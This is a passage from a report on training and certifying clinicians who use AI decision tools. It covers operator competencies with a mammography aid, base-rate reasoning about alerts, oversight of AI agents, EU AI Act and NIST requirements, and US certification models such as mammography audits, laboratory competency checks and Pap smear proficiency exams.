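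The sharpest disagreement is about technical knowledge. Tsuei gives the ability to explain how deep learning works as an example of a foundational skill, and Gaur, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AI in UK Medical Education*, also include technical knowledge among the essentials. Cao and colleagues do not list it separately in their proposed tiers. Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, reviewed 58 articles and found that writers disagreed about how much physicians need to understand of AI's inner workings.

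One reason to teach operators how an AI tool works is that it often fails without any outward sign. An emergency physician interviewed by Park and colleagues compared an algorithm to a car engine. Drivers don't need to build engines, but they can feel a faulty one shake or lose power. A faulty AI tool still returns a result that looks normal, so the physician argued that users need to know enough about the mechanism to anticipate trouble.

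Tsuei notes that some models change as they take in new data, and their performance can drift. A doctor who doesn't know this may keep relying on a tool just as much while it gets worse. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* argues that learners should understand how LLMs generate text and why they make things up, because fluent prose can hide weak reasoning.

Gazquez-Garcia and colleagues argue that clinicians can use AI without fully understanding how it works, just as they accurately interpret ultrasound images without fully understanding the physics. The comparison works well for a mammography aid that outlines a region, because the radiologist can look at the region and judge it, but less well for a risk score alone, which gives the operator nothing to inspect.

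Some critics also think that operators mainly need to know their own field. A specialist in crowns and dentures told Park and colleagues that students who neglect the basics of dentistry won't be able to tell whether an AI-generated design follows those basics. Another of their experts said that doctors don't need to learn machine learning, and that a course on it succeeds if it inspires a few students to become developers. Some writers in the review by Schuitmaker and colleagues say that users don't need to understand every part of a model as long as someone can validate its results.

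In *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, nine of 20 clinicians saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm or the number of layers in the model. A certification test with a large technical component would fail many people who may be using their tools well. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of 115 studies, estimates that only 19.6% of physicians and trainees have a high level of AI knowledge, and what they know is mostly conceptual.

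Tsuei's editorial cites a study in which better prompts improved the answers of advanced LLMs less than those of weaker ones. Tsuei concludes that writing prompts may matter less as models improve and that choosing the right model may matter more. But understanding how AI works is still the base of the framework.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they use "technical" to mean different things. In *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, technical competency means reading the results of a validation study and understanding whether they apply elsewhere. Hardly anyone wants operators to build models. Only one of the seven papers reviewed by Gazquez-Garcia and colleagues mentioned programming, and *AI literacy in undergraduate medical education* excludes developing algorithms from what medical students should have to do. The two sides still disagree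 about whether operators should spend their limited study time on how models learn or on where their own tool fails.

For a fixed tool with a narrow task, the experiments described earlier support the second option. Wang's participants benefited from seeing how an AI had performed on similar cases, and residents with more clinical experience were better at resisting misleading estimates. But knowledge of the field alone is not enough, since even very experienced radiologists did badly when Dratsch and colleagues gave them wrong suggestions.

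*When is AI “just another innovation”?* ties what users need to know to the kind of tool. Users of a fixed alert may need to understand false positives and false negatives, while users of a generative system such as an LLM need to know that it can invent facts and that its answer depends on how they phrase the question. A developer can list the common failures of a mammography aid, but nobody can list everything an LLM might get wrong, so a general idea of how it produces text is more useful to LLM users.

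Researchers could settle much of this with a trial that randomly assigns operators to two hours of training, either on how the model learned or on examples of its mistakes, and then compares the two groups' decisions.

### Observable behaviour with a mammography aid

An assessor can't watch someone "understand AI limitations", so a general competency must be restated as an action the operator performs with a particular tool. Suppose a hospital has a mammography aid that gives each image a suspicion score and outlines the region that led to a high score. The developer validated it on women aged 50 to 69 and warns in the manual that it often flags surgical scars.

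| Task | What a proficient radiologist does | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Check the intended use | Compares the patient and the image with the developer's stated limits | Uses the score for a 35-year-old without noticing that she is outside them |
| Form a first reading | Records a finding before opening the score | Writes the finding only after seeing the outline |
| Interpret the score | Can say roughly how many such alerts turn out to be cancer in this clinic | Takes "90% accurate" to mean a 90% chance of cancer |
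| Spot a known failure | Recognizes a scar and checks whether it explains the mark | Recalls the woman because of the mark alone |
| Override and record why | Rejects the alert and gives a reason that a colleague could check | Writes "disagree with AI" |
| Report a fault | Tells the responsible person when scores stop appearing or look wrong repeatedly | Works around the problem and tells nobody |

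Checking the intended use takes little technical knowledge, but the radiologist has to know its limits. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Health Research* recommends training students to recognize when an output is likely to be unreliable because the patient differs from the population used to develop the model. A radiologist at a workstation can't work this out from scratch, so someone else at the hospital has to study the validation data and turn it into a short list of exclusions. Cao and colleagues similarly leave the analysis of patient subgroups to superusers.

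The unaided first reading is missing from both the 21 items on the Chinese list and Cao and colleagues' sample behaviours. This is odd, because a first reading may limit automation bias and lets a trainer see whether the software changed the radiologist's mind. Verdonk (2026), in *Why Medical Education Without Artificial Intelligence Still Matters*, argues that medical schools should set minimum standards for unaided work, because doctors will sometimes have to practise without AI. First readings would give them regular practice at working unaided.

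An AI tool's known failures are specific to that product, and sometimes to one version of it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* therefore recommends that physicians appraise specific tools, including their documented failures and how well their reported performance applies to local patients. A radiologist who moves to a hospital with a different tool can still recognize a scar but has to learn the new tool's likely mistakes.

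A written reason for an override is useful once the outcome is known. If a radiologist dismisses an alert and the patient turns out to have cancer, a reviewer can see from the reason whether the radiologist misread the image or dismissed the alert out of habit. Reasons for accepting an alert are just as informative, since an unexplained acceptance may be a careful judgement or a reflex.

An operator's ability to override a tool and report problems also depends on the employer. *Beyond Automation* argues that clinicians need time, authority and a way to escalate problems before they can challenge an automated output. A radiologist who catches every planted error in an exam may still accept false alerts in a clinic that allows thirty seconds per image, and more training won't fix that.

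An assessor also has to decide how much each behaviour counts. Gong and colleagues propose an exam station where an AI system's output conflicts with the clinical facts. Students can earn up to 50 points for communicating with the patient, 30 for ethical judgement and 20 for checking the AI's data. A student could score zero for checking the data and still get 80 out of 100. This weighting may be reasonable for a general medical course, but it would be a poor measure of proficiency with a diagnostic tool.

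### What a positive result means when the disease is rare

Interpreting a score takes some arithmetic. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool clears. Suppose the mammography aid has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1% of the women have cancer.

Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and the aid flags 9 of them. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 990 women without cancer, which is 99 women. The aid therefore flags 108 women in total, and the chance that a flagged woman has cancer is 9 in 108, or about 8%.

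The general formula, where *p* is the share of patients with the disease, is

share of positive outputs that are correct = sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The same tool gives very different results in different clinics.

| Patients with the disease | Positive outputs that are correct | Negative outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 5% | 99.9% |
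| 1% | 8% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 98.8% |
| 30% | 79% | 95.5% |

The cancer rate in the top row is close to the rate in the German screening study, and the lower rows could describe clinics for women who already have a lump. A radiologist who works in both settings should react differently in each to the same alert from the same software.

Using odds makes this calculation quicker to do in one's head. With these figures, the aid flags 90% of women with cancer and 10% of women without it, so an alert multiplies the odds of cancer by nine. If 1% of women have cancer, the odds are 1 to 99 before the alert and 9 to 99 after it, which is 1 to 11, or one chance in 12.

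Once a radiologist has read a woman's images as normal, she is less likely to have cancer than the average woman screened, so an alert from the aid is more likely to be false. Suppose the radiologist, working alone, detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and the radiologist calls 20 of those normal along with 8,910 healthy women. If the aid's mistakes are unrelated to the radiologist's, it flags 18 of the 20 and 891 of the healthy women. Only 2% of the alerts that contradict the radiologist are correct. The true figure would be different because some images are hard for both.

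The German software's alerts also contradicted the radiologist, but a larger share of them, at least 9%, pointed to a cancer. The software's threshold was much stricter, and fewer than 1% of the women in the AI group had an alert.

An alert calls for a second look even when only a low percentage of alerts are correct, but it is far from a diagnosis. In the example with 1,000 women, a radiologist who dismissed all 108 alerts would be right about 99 of them but would lose the aid's help with nine cancers. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the task. An executive at a company that makes AI for cancer diagnosis told Park and colleagues that sensitivity matters most in breast screening, even if it means more false positives, whereas the same trade-off could disrupt work with chest X-rays.

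Cao and colleagues place this kind of reasoning in tier 2. Their example is a superuser who checks whether a diagnostic tool misses too many cases in a particular screening population. That makes sense for deciding whether to buy the tool, but every radiologist who sees an alert has to decide how seriously to take it, so all operators should learn the basic calculation.

### When the tool acts before anyone looks

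The six behaviours are based on a tool that gives one output and then waits. An AI agent instead takes a series of steps towards a goal, using other software. In a breast clinic, an agent might find a woman's earlier mammograms, collect her medical history, run the detection aid, draft a report and book a follow-up appointment. The radiologist might see nothing until the draft is ready.

Small error rates add up over such a sequence. If each of the five steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right in about 90% of cases. An early mistake can also be hard to see in the final draft. If the agent retrieves another woman's earlier mammogram, the draft may describe a convincing change between images of two different women. A radiologist who only checks whether the report reads well will probably approve it.

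Cao and colleagues put the supervision of agents in tier 1, which applies to every clinician. The operator should know what the agent may do, which records it may open, and when it must stop and hand the case to a person. In their example, an agent requests a patient's social history to renew a prescription. A proficient clinician notices that the task doesn't require it and refuses. If the agent works inside the hospital's record system, the clinician also confirms that it has the right patient's record open.

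This changes most of the tasks in the mammography example. The intended use now includes the agent's permissions as well as the type of patient. The radiologist still needs to read the images before seeing the draft, but must also check where the agent got its facts. Cao and colleagues recommend requiring the agent to cite its sources, and logging its actions and every time a person overrules it.

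An agent is also harder to override. An operator can reject a wrong score before anyone acts on it, but rejecting an agent's draft report doesn't cancel an appointment the agent has already booked or recall a letter it has sent. The operator has to be able to interrupt the agent and undo its actions, and the safest arrangement is for the agent to pause for approval before any step that affects the patient.

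Those pauses also help an assessor, because one approval at the end of five steps doesn't show which steps the operator checked. If the agent stops after retrieving the images and again before booking the appointment, the assessor can place a seeded error at each point and calculate over-reliance separately for each.

Some clinicians probably cannot do all of this during a normal working day. Reading a full log may take as long as doing the task by hand, and people who are short of time will skim it. The hospital has to decide in advance which steps need a person's approval and which it can monitor in other ways.

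Cao and colleagues describe an invented case of the second kind. An agent that writes discharge summaries becomes less accurate after the hospital changes its template for clinical notes. A monitoring dashboard shows that accuracy has fallen below a 95% threshold, so no individual doctor has to notice the decline. The director of clinical informatics then restores the previous version. If the hospital can't restore an earlier version, staff switch the agent off and write the summaries themselves. Cao and colleagues recommend rehearsing this fallback with the automation turned off, because it only works if staff can still do the job.

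## What do laws, regulators and standards require of operators?

The EU and US rules described here don't make operators pass a test before they use an AI decision tool. Most duties fall on the companies that make the tools and the employers that use them. The EU's AI Act requires employers to support their staff's AI literacy, and from late 2027 it will also require them to assign competent people to oversee the riskier tools. The clearest call for certification comes from a voluntary US framework.

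### Who has duties under the AI Act

The human oversight rules in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, cover only systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, lists examples including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. It also lists remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on security footage against a police database. AI medical devices remain high-risk after an amendment in July 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

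The Act defines an "operator" as a provider, manufacturer, deployer, importer, distributor or authorized representative, which is a different group from the operators discussed in this report. The definition appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the changes marked. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it professionally under its own authority. In the German screening study, the provider would be Vara and the deployer would be the screening site.

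A radiologist employed at that site is neither the provider nor the deployer. Under the Act, this is a person to whom the deployer has assigned human oversight, and the duties fall on the provider and the deployer. A radiologist who runs a private practice alone would also be a deployer, and would have to meet a deployer's duties personally.

### AI literacy since July 2026

Article 4 of the Act covers AI systems in general, not just high-risk ones, and has applied since 2 February 2025. Under the original wording, providers and deployers had to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operated AI on their behalf.

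The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Organizations must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under a new sentence in that text, they don't have to guarantee any individual a specific level of literacy.

Suppose a hospital sends its radiologists on a two-hour course, and one of them still believes afterwards that "90% accurate" means a 90% chance of cancer. Under the old wording, a regulator could have asked whether that radiologist's literacy was sufficient and whether the hospital had done its best. Now the hospital can answer that it supported the radiologist's learning and was not required to guarantee the result.

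The hospital still has to consider what its staff already know, how they will use the AI and whom it will affect. A single online course for everyone from receptionists to radiologists would therefore be hard to defend. In its guidance on the old wording, the European Commission warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient", and that high-risk systems might need additional measures.

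The amendment probably changes less in practice than the change in wording suggests, because Article 4 never required a test. Under the Commission's guidance on the original version, employers did not have to measure what their staff knew. They did not need to issue training certificates either, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, which says they could keep internal records of training instead.

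The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Even a "sufficient level" of AI literacy would therefore not have meant that someone was proficient.

A recital (a numbered explanation at the start of an EU law) in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. Stakeholders had reported that a strict duty would not suit every kind of organization, and data indicated that it added to the burden of compliance, especially for smaller firms.

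These reasons are stronger for a small firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails than for a hospital that uses AI to look for cancer. Lawmakers could have kept the stricter wording only for high-risk systems. Patients may lose little from the looser wording, however, since the Lahore trials could not show whether AI courses reduce over-reliance. The recital covers the cost of the duty but not whether literacy training improves decisions.

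The amendment also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on the Act, to recommend common objectives for AI literacy. These measures could make courses more alike, but they don't create an exam.

### What the tool must allow a person to do

Article 14, which the July amendment left unchanged, comes closer to describing proficiency. It lists five things that people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to do. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies the list to the mammography aid described earlier.

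| What the person must be able to do | Example with a mammography aid |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Knows that the aid often flags scars, and notices when scores stop appearing |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Knows that an outline on the screen can make a harmless area look suspicious |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows that only about 8% of alerts are correct in a clinic where 1% of women have cancer |
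| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Can keep a reading of "normal" despite an alert |
| Interrupt the system safely | Can stop an AI agent before it books a follow-up appointment |

The second item is unusual for a law in naming automation bias, but it only requires that people be able to remain aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice still misled the trained doctors in Lahore and the junior residents who doubted it.

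Article 14 also names automation bias but not under-reliance. A radiologist who dismisses every alert is using the power to override and is in no danger of automation bias. The requirement to interpret the system's output correctly should rule this out, but a provider that reads the list literally could design its warnings and training entirely around excessive trust. Too much scepticism can also lower accuracy, as it did for the tutors.

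A provider can build safeguards into the product, such as the German software's delayed alert, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the instructions might require radiologists to complete a set of practice cases before they use the aid.

Such an instruction could have legal force, because deployers must take appropriate measures to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. A provider could therefore probably create a training or testing requirement for its own tool that the Act doesn't contain. A provider that fears blame for users' mistakes has a reason to do so, but a demanding requirement would make the tool harder to sell.

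The instructions must also state the system's accuracy. This helps hospitals compare products, but Wang's experiment suggests that it helps the people who use them very little.

#### Two people for biometric matches

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before a deployer acts on it.

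A second check can reduce over-reliance a lot if the two people work independently. If each analyst accepts 40% of wrong matches, both will accept the same wrong match only 16% of the time. But if each also rejects 5% of correct matches, the pair will fail to confirm almost 10% of them. The benefit shrinks if the same features mislead both analysts, or if the second knows that the first has approved the match.

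This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. When police use the system to identify people after the event, a separate rule still prohibits them from making a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the system's output. That rule does not require a second trained analyst.

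### What employers must provide

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The July amendment did not change the article.

The article doesn't define "necessary" or set a pass mark, so each employer has to make the first judgement about how much competence is enough. It lists competence and training separately, which suggests that a record of course attendance is not enough by itself. Suppose one hospital keeps a list of the radiologists who attended a lecture, and another records how each radiologist responded to 50 cases with deliberately inserted errors. The Act doesn't require the second hospital's test, but that hospital could make a much better case that its radiologists are competent.

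The new sentence in Article 4, which frees employers from guaranteeing that any individual reaches a given level of AI literacy, limits only the general literacy duty. A hospital would still have to put competent people in charge of a high-risk mammography aid.

Authority and support cover conditions that the operator can't control, such as permission to overrule an alert and probably enough time to look at the image again. An employer that doesn't provide these conditions might breach Article 26 even if all its radiologists are highly skilled.

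Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. A hospital depends on its radiologists to recognize a fault and know whom to tell. Deployers that control the input data must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose.

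Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short to measure radiologists' reliance on the system in breast screening, where it can take years to find out which rejected alerts were cancers. By then, a site that kept its logs for only six months may be unable to match those cancers with the radiologists' decisions. Other laws may require sites to keep the logs longer.

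The Commission is due to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26. It must also ask Europe's standards organizations for standards that help providers and deployers meet their duties for high-risk systems. The guidelines or the standards could explain what competence means for a particular kind of tool, but the Act doesn't require either to include a test.

### When the high-risk duties start

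Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in one of the Act's annexes, such as CV sorting, credit scoring and biometric identification. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. Under the original timetable, all the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties after delays to the technical standards and to the national systems for checking products.

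Older tools may be exempt from these duties for longer. The rules for high-risk systems will apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

A private clinic could therefore buy a mammography aid in early 2028 and use it for years without coming under Article 26. It is unclear whether a model update like those during the German study would count as a significant change and so bring the tool under the rules.

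The Commission can also narrow Article 14 for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where product laws already give equal or better protection, so that it can limit certain duties in the AI Act. These include duties under Article 14 but not Article 26. A developer of medical AI might then have fewer duties under the Act to design for human oversight, while the hospital would still have to find competent people. A proposal from December 2025 would go further and make the medical device rules the main framework for these tools, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

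Since the amendment, Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act no longer apply directly to AI in products covered by the EU's machinery law. The Act therefore gives a factory worker who supervises a machine's AI safety system less protection than it gives a radiologist, though the machinery law still applies.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider intended, so Articles 14 and 26 may not cover a doctor who asks a general-purpose chatbot for a diagnosis. The employer's duty to support AI literacy still applies. If a hospital turns the chatbot into a high-risk diagnostic aid, it becomes the provider and takes on a developer's duties.

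The chatbot's original developer must then cooperate with the hospital, including by telling it about the system's known limitations and failure modes. A radiologist or physician would need this information to know which outputs to check. The developer can avoid this duty by stating clearly that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A hospital that does so anyway will have to discover the failures through its own tests.

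### Proficiency in the NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework addresses proficiency more directly than the AI Act does. It divides AI risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage). MAP 3.4 calls on organizations to define, assess and document processes for "operator and practitioner proficiency", along with relevant technical standards and certifications.

NIST's *Map*, part of an online playbook for the framework, suggests that organizations designing, developing or deploying AI identify the skills operators need and set proficiency requirements. It also suggests that they write training materials on how to use the system and where it is known to fail, develop certification procedures for operating it "within defined contexts of use", and explain which uses fall outside those limits.

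An alert from the mammography aid is more likely to be correct where cancer is more common, so a certificate for the aid might cover routine screening of women aged 50 to 69 but not work in a clinic where 30% of the women have cancer.

NIST also recommends involving operators while the system is still a prototype, and testing it under realistic conditions. A radiologist who works through a realistic list of patients may find that an alert appears too late or covers the area that needs checking. If the developer discovers such problems only after launch, the hospital may end up training people to work around them.

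Several of the other actions concern the tool's output. Organizations should verify that people can interpret it without ambiguity and that any explanation is as complex as the problem requires. They should also track how operators and AI perform together and use the results to make improvements. Under this approach, a high over-reliance rate could justify redesigning the alert as well as retraining the radiologist.

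The playbook doesn't specify how many cases a test should contain, what the pass mark should be or who should award the certificate. Companies can therefore design tests to suit very different jobs, but a company could also count a ten-minute video and a signature as certification.

Other questions in the playbook are closer to what an auditor would ask, such as how the organization assesses whether its personnel have the skills, training, resources and domain knowledge they need. A European hospital could use its answer to show how it chose competent people under Article 26, even though the framework has no legal force in the EU.

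#### Separate tests for people and models

Autio, Schwartz and colleagues wrote NIST's companion profile to the framework, which covers generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. myctrl.tools' *MAP-3* lists the profile's actions on proficiency. These include developing certification programmes that test how well people manage the risks of generative AI, and keeping tests of human proficiency separate from tests of what the AI can do.

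A combined score can conceal an operator's carelessness when the tool is good. A radiologist who accepts every output from a tool that is right 95% of the time scores 95% but catches none of the tool's errors. The better operator in the earlier worked example caught 70% of the errors made by a tool that was right 90% of the time, yet scored 92.5%.

The same problem arises when a developer updates a tool. If its accuracy improves between two sittings of an exam, the later candidates may score higher without being more skilled. An assessor can avoid this by giving all candidates the same set of outputs and reporting over-reliance and under-reliance rates separately from the tool's accuracy.

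A model's performance on its own doesn't show how well people will perform when using it, either. In the Lahore access trial, GPT-4o did better alone than the doctors using it, so a hospital that bought the model because of its solo score would have expected too much from its doctors.

The profile also recommends evaluating whether people can accurately understand where content came from, and adding this subject to existing training. For example, a physician reading a summary of a patient's history should be able to tell which statements came from the medical record and which the LLM inferred.

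In the seeded-error trial, ChatGPT's mistakes misled doctors who knew the advice came from ChatGPT. A certificate that tested only whether people recognize AI-generated content would miss this weakness.

#### Voluntary and under revision

Autio and colleagues note that NIST released the framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. A hospital doesn't break a law by ignoring MAP 3.4. It could still make the actions binding on a supplier through a contract, for example by requiring training materials and a test with every new tool.

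NIST is also revising the framework. In December 2026, it released a draft successor for public comment, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2026). NIST plans to update the playbook after revising the framework, so an organization that builds a certification scheme on MAP 3.4 now may have to revise the scheme later.

### US medical rules

In US medicine, some rules apply to the doctor and others to the product. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license doctors, holds doctors responsible for how they use AI. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman because of a false alert therefore can't simply blame the software.

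Responsibility gives doctors a reason to be careful, but they can't learn from it in advance whether they are good at catching the tool's errors. Employers also control many of the conditions that affect a doctor's decisions. The AI Act gives employers part of the duty by requiring them to provide support, which a rule covering only doctors would not do.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, makes training a condition for some AI products. The manufacturer has to meet such conditions, which include the training programme and test described earlier for retinal diagnostic software.

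The FDA's training condition is stricter than the EU's literacy duty in one respect, because someone has to measure what the training achieves. An employer can comply with Article 4 without finding out whether its course changed anything. But the FDA's condition covers only how to take images, so it would not prepare a radiologist to accept or reject a second opinion.

### The rules side by side

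| Rule | Who is bound | Training | Test of the operator | Certificate | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Must support AI literacy, with no guaranteed level | No | No | 2 February 2025, with the current wording since 27 July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems, and deployers of biometric identification | Two trained people must confirm a biometric match, with exceptions | No | No | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
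| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | People who oversee the system must have the necessary training and competence | No | No | Same dates as Article 14 |
| NIST framework, MAP 3.4 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Suggests training materials | Suggests proficiency requirements | Suggests certification procedures for defined contexts | January 2023, now under revision |
| NIST generative AI profile | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Suggests adding content transparency to existing courses | Suggests testing people separately from models | Suggests certification programmes | Already available |
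| FDA rules for retinal diagnostic software | Manufacturers | Require a programme on taking good images | No, the test evaluates the programme | No | Already in force |

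## How do other fields certify people to use consequential tools?

Other fields already check the people who use important tools, and some test each person. In the US, doctors who read mammograms must complete supervised practice, and laboratory staff must show a qualified colleague that they can do each test. People who read Pap smears take an exam every year. The Pap smear exam has the most evidence about its effects, and the profession still disputes its value.

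| US scheme | What a person must do | Who judges | How often | After a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Read 240 examinations under supervision, then 960 every two years | A supervising physician at first, then a colleague who audits results | Yearly audit | No minimum score |
| Laboratory testing | Pass six checks on the tests they run | A qualified technical consultant or supervisor | Twice in the first year, then yearly | Further training |
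| Pap smears | Score 90% on ten slides | An approved testing programme | Yearly | Retests, and after three failures a ban until the person passes |

### Mammography: hours, cases and an audit

The *Quality standards* for mammography in the Code of Federal Regulations set separate requirements for equipment and readers. The FDA must authorize the equipment. Readers need a medical licence and either certification from an approved specialty board or at least three months of formal training in reading mammograms. New readers must also have 60 hours of education and read 240 examinations under direct supervision within six months.

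After that, readers must interpret at least 960 examinations every two years and earn 15 education credits every three years. Someone who falls short of 960 must return to supervised reading before working independently again.

The regulation's closest equivalent to a rule about new tools covers new imaging techniques, which it calls modalities. Before physicians can independently read images from an unfamiliar modality, they need at least eight hours of training in it. The technologists who take the images and the physicists who survey the machines also need eight hours. This clause doesn't require a test, so a radiologist can meet it without showing that they learned anything.

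The eight-hour training rule probably doesn't apply to AI mammography aids. It covers new mammographic modalities, and the eCFR defines a modality as a technology for radiography, whereas an AI aid analyses existing X-ray images. A hospital that switches to a new kind of X-ray imaging must make sure its radiologists have the training, but it can probably add an AI aid without training them.

The regulation does require facilities to measure results. At least once a year, each facility must calculate three figures for every reader: the share of women with positive mammograms who turn out to have cancer, the number of cancers detected per 1,000 women screened, and the share of screening mammograms that lead to a request for more images. One of the facility's own physicians reviews the figures and tells the other readers their results.

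Small numbers limit what the audit can show about one reader. A reader who just meets the minimum interprets about 480 examinations a year. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, as in the German screening study, that reader sees about three cancers a year. Missing one of them could be carelessness or bad luck. Recalls are far more common, so the audit measures false alarms more reliably than missed cancers.

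The audit also measures the radiologist and any AI aid together, so it can't show how well the radiologist uses the aid unless the facility keeps each first reading and the aid's output. Facilities must already review a woman's earlier mammograms when they learn she has breast cancer. If they had kept the first readings and the aid's output, the same review would uncover alerts that a radiologist had wrongly dismissed.

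### Laboratories: training doesn't count as competence

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees US clinical laboratories, requires them to train staff and assess their competence. According to CMS's *Assessing Personnel Competency*, neither a training record nor an ordinary staff appraisal meets the assessment requirement. An assessor must carry out six checks on everyone who performs tests of moderate or high complexity.

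A hospital could adapt all six for its mammography aid.

| Laboratory check | Possible version for a mammography aid |
|---|---|
| Watch the person carry out a routine test | Watch the radiologist read an ordinary list of patients with the aid |
| Monitor how the person records and reports results | See whether the radiologist gives a reason for accepting or rejecting each alert |
| Review worksheets and quality-control records | Compare first readings with final ones |
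| Watch the person check and maintain the instrument | See whether the radiologist notices that scores have stopped appearing |
| Give the person samples with known results | Give the radiologist old cases with confirmed diagnoses, including some that the aid got wrong |
| Assess problem-solving | Ask what the radiologist would do if the number of alerts suddenly doubled |

The fifth check is the closest to a seeded-error test, but CMS doesn't accept good results on test samples as a substitute for the other five. This is sensible, because a technician may take special care over a sample that is obviously a test. Watching routine work and reviewing records can show how the technician works the rest of the time.

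Laboratories must assess each person's competence twice in their first year of testing patients' samples and at least once a year after that. For highly complex tests, a technical supervisor does the assessment or delegates it in writing to a qualified general supervisor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical supervisor qualifications* require technical supervisors to have education and either training or experience in the specialty, so they know the work they assess.

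When a laboratory buys a new analyser or changes its method, staff should be trained and competent before they report patients' results. This is a better model for AI tools than mammography's eight hours of instruction. Under a similar rule, a radiologist would have to show competence with a new AI tool before using it on patients, however many hours of instruction that took.

The system is also flexible. The simplest tests, which US law calls "waived", don't require a competency assessment, although CMS still expects laboratories to train the staff who run them. A hospital could similarly require an assessment for software that helps detect cancer but not for software that sorts appointment requests. Laboratory directors who do all the testing themselves can demonstrate competence by analysing outside test samples or having someone else review their work, and radiologists who practise alone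 could do the same.

The main weakness is that employers assess their own staff. A laboratory short of technicians has a reason to pass them. The CMS brochure doesn't set a common pass mark for the six checks, so two laboratories could follow the same procedure and accept quite different levels of skill.

### Pap smears: a yearly exam for each person

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix, which laboratory staff examine under a microscope for signs of cancer. A technician called a cytotechnologist usually screens the slide first and marks suspicious cells for a pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from cells and tissue. Some pathologists screen slides without a cytotechnologist.

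In 1987, *The Wall Street Journal* blamed missed cervical cancers on overworked and poorly trained laboratory staff. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring tests for the people who read the slides. CMS's *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009) recounts the delay in carrying it out. A national test needed an estimated 26,000 slides with agreed diagnoses. When the government invited companies in 1993 to collect them, none made an offer. Maryland's programme began in 1995, and nationwide testing followed only in 2005.

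An exam for an AI tool would also need many cases with known answers, but hospitals can copy digital images, unlike glass slides, which are each unique and can break or fade.

#### How the exam works

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* requires people who read Pap smears to examine ten slides in two hours and score at least 90%. Anyone who fails must take another ten-slide test within 45 days of the laboratory learning of the failure. After a second failure, the laboratory must provide extra training and have someone recheck the person's new slides. Anyone who fails a third test, this one with 20 slides, must stop reading Pap smears until they complete 35 hours of further education and pass a retest.

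Candidates sort each slide into one of four categories: unsatisfactory, normal, low-grade abnormality, or high-grade abnormality, which includes cancer. They earn ten points for a correct answer and lose five for calling a high-grade slide normal. Someone who makes that mistake and gets the other nine slides right scores 85 and fails. By February 2006, this error accounted for 244 of the 438 failures among cytotechnologists in the first national programme, according to the CDC, the US public health agency.

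An exam for people who use AI tools could apply the same principle. A candidate could fail automatically for dismissing a correct alert for an obvious cancer, but lose a few points for accepting a false alert that leads only to a second look.

#### What happened to the pass rate

CMS's *Cytology Proficiency Test Results* (2022) and its *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics* for 2025 show that failure rates on cytology proficiency tests fell soon after nationwide testing began.

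| | 2005 | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tested | 12,831 | 12,070 | 8,535 |
| Share who failed | 9% | 3% | 3% |
| Pathologists working without a cytotechnologist | 468 | 390 | 183 |
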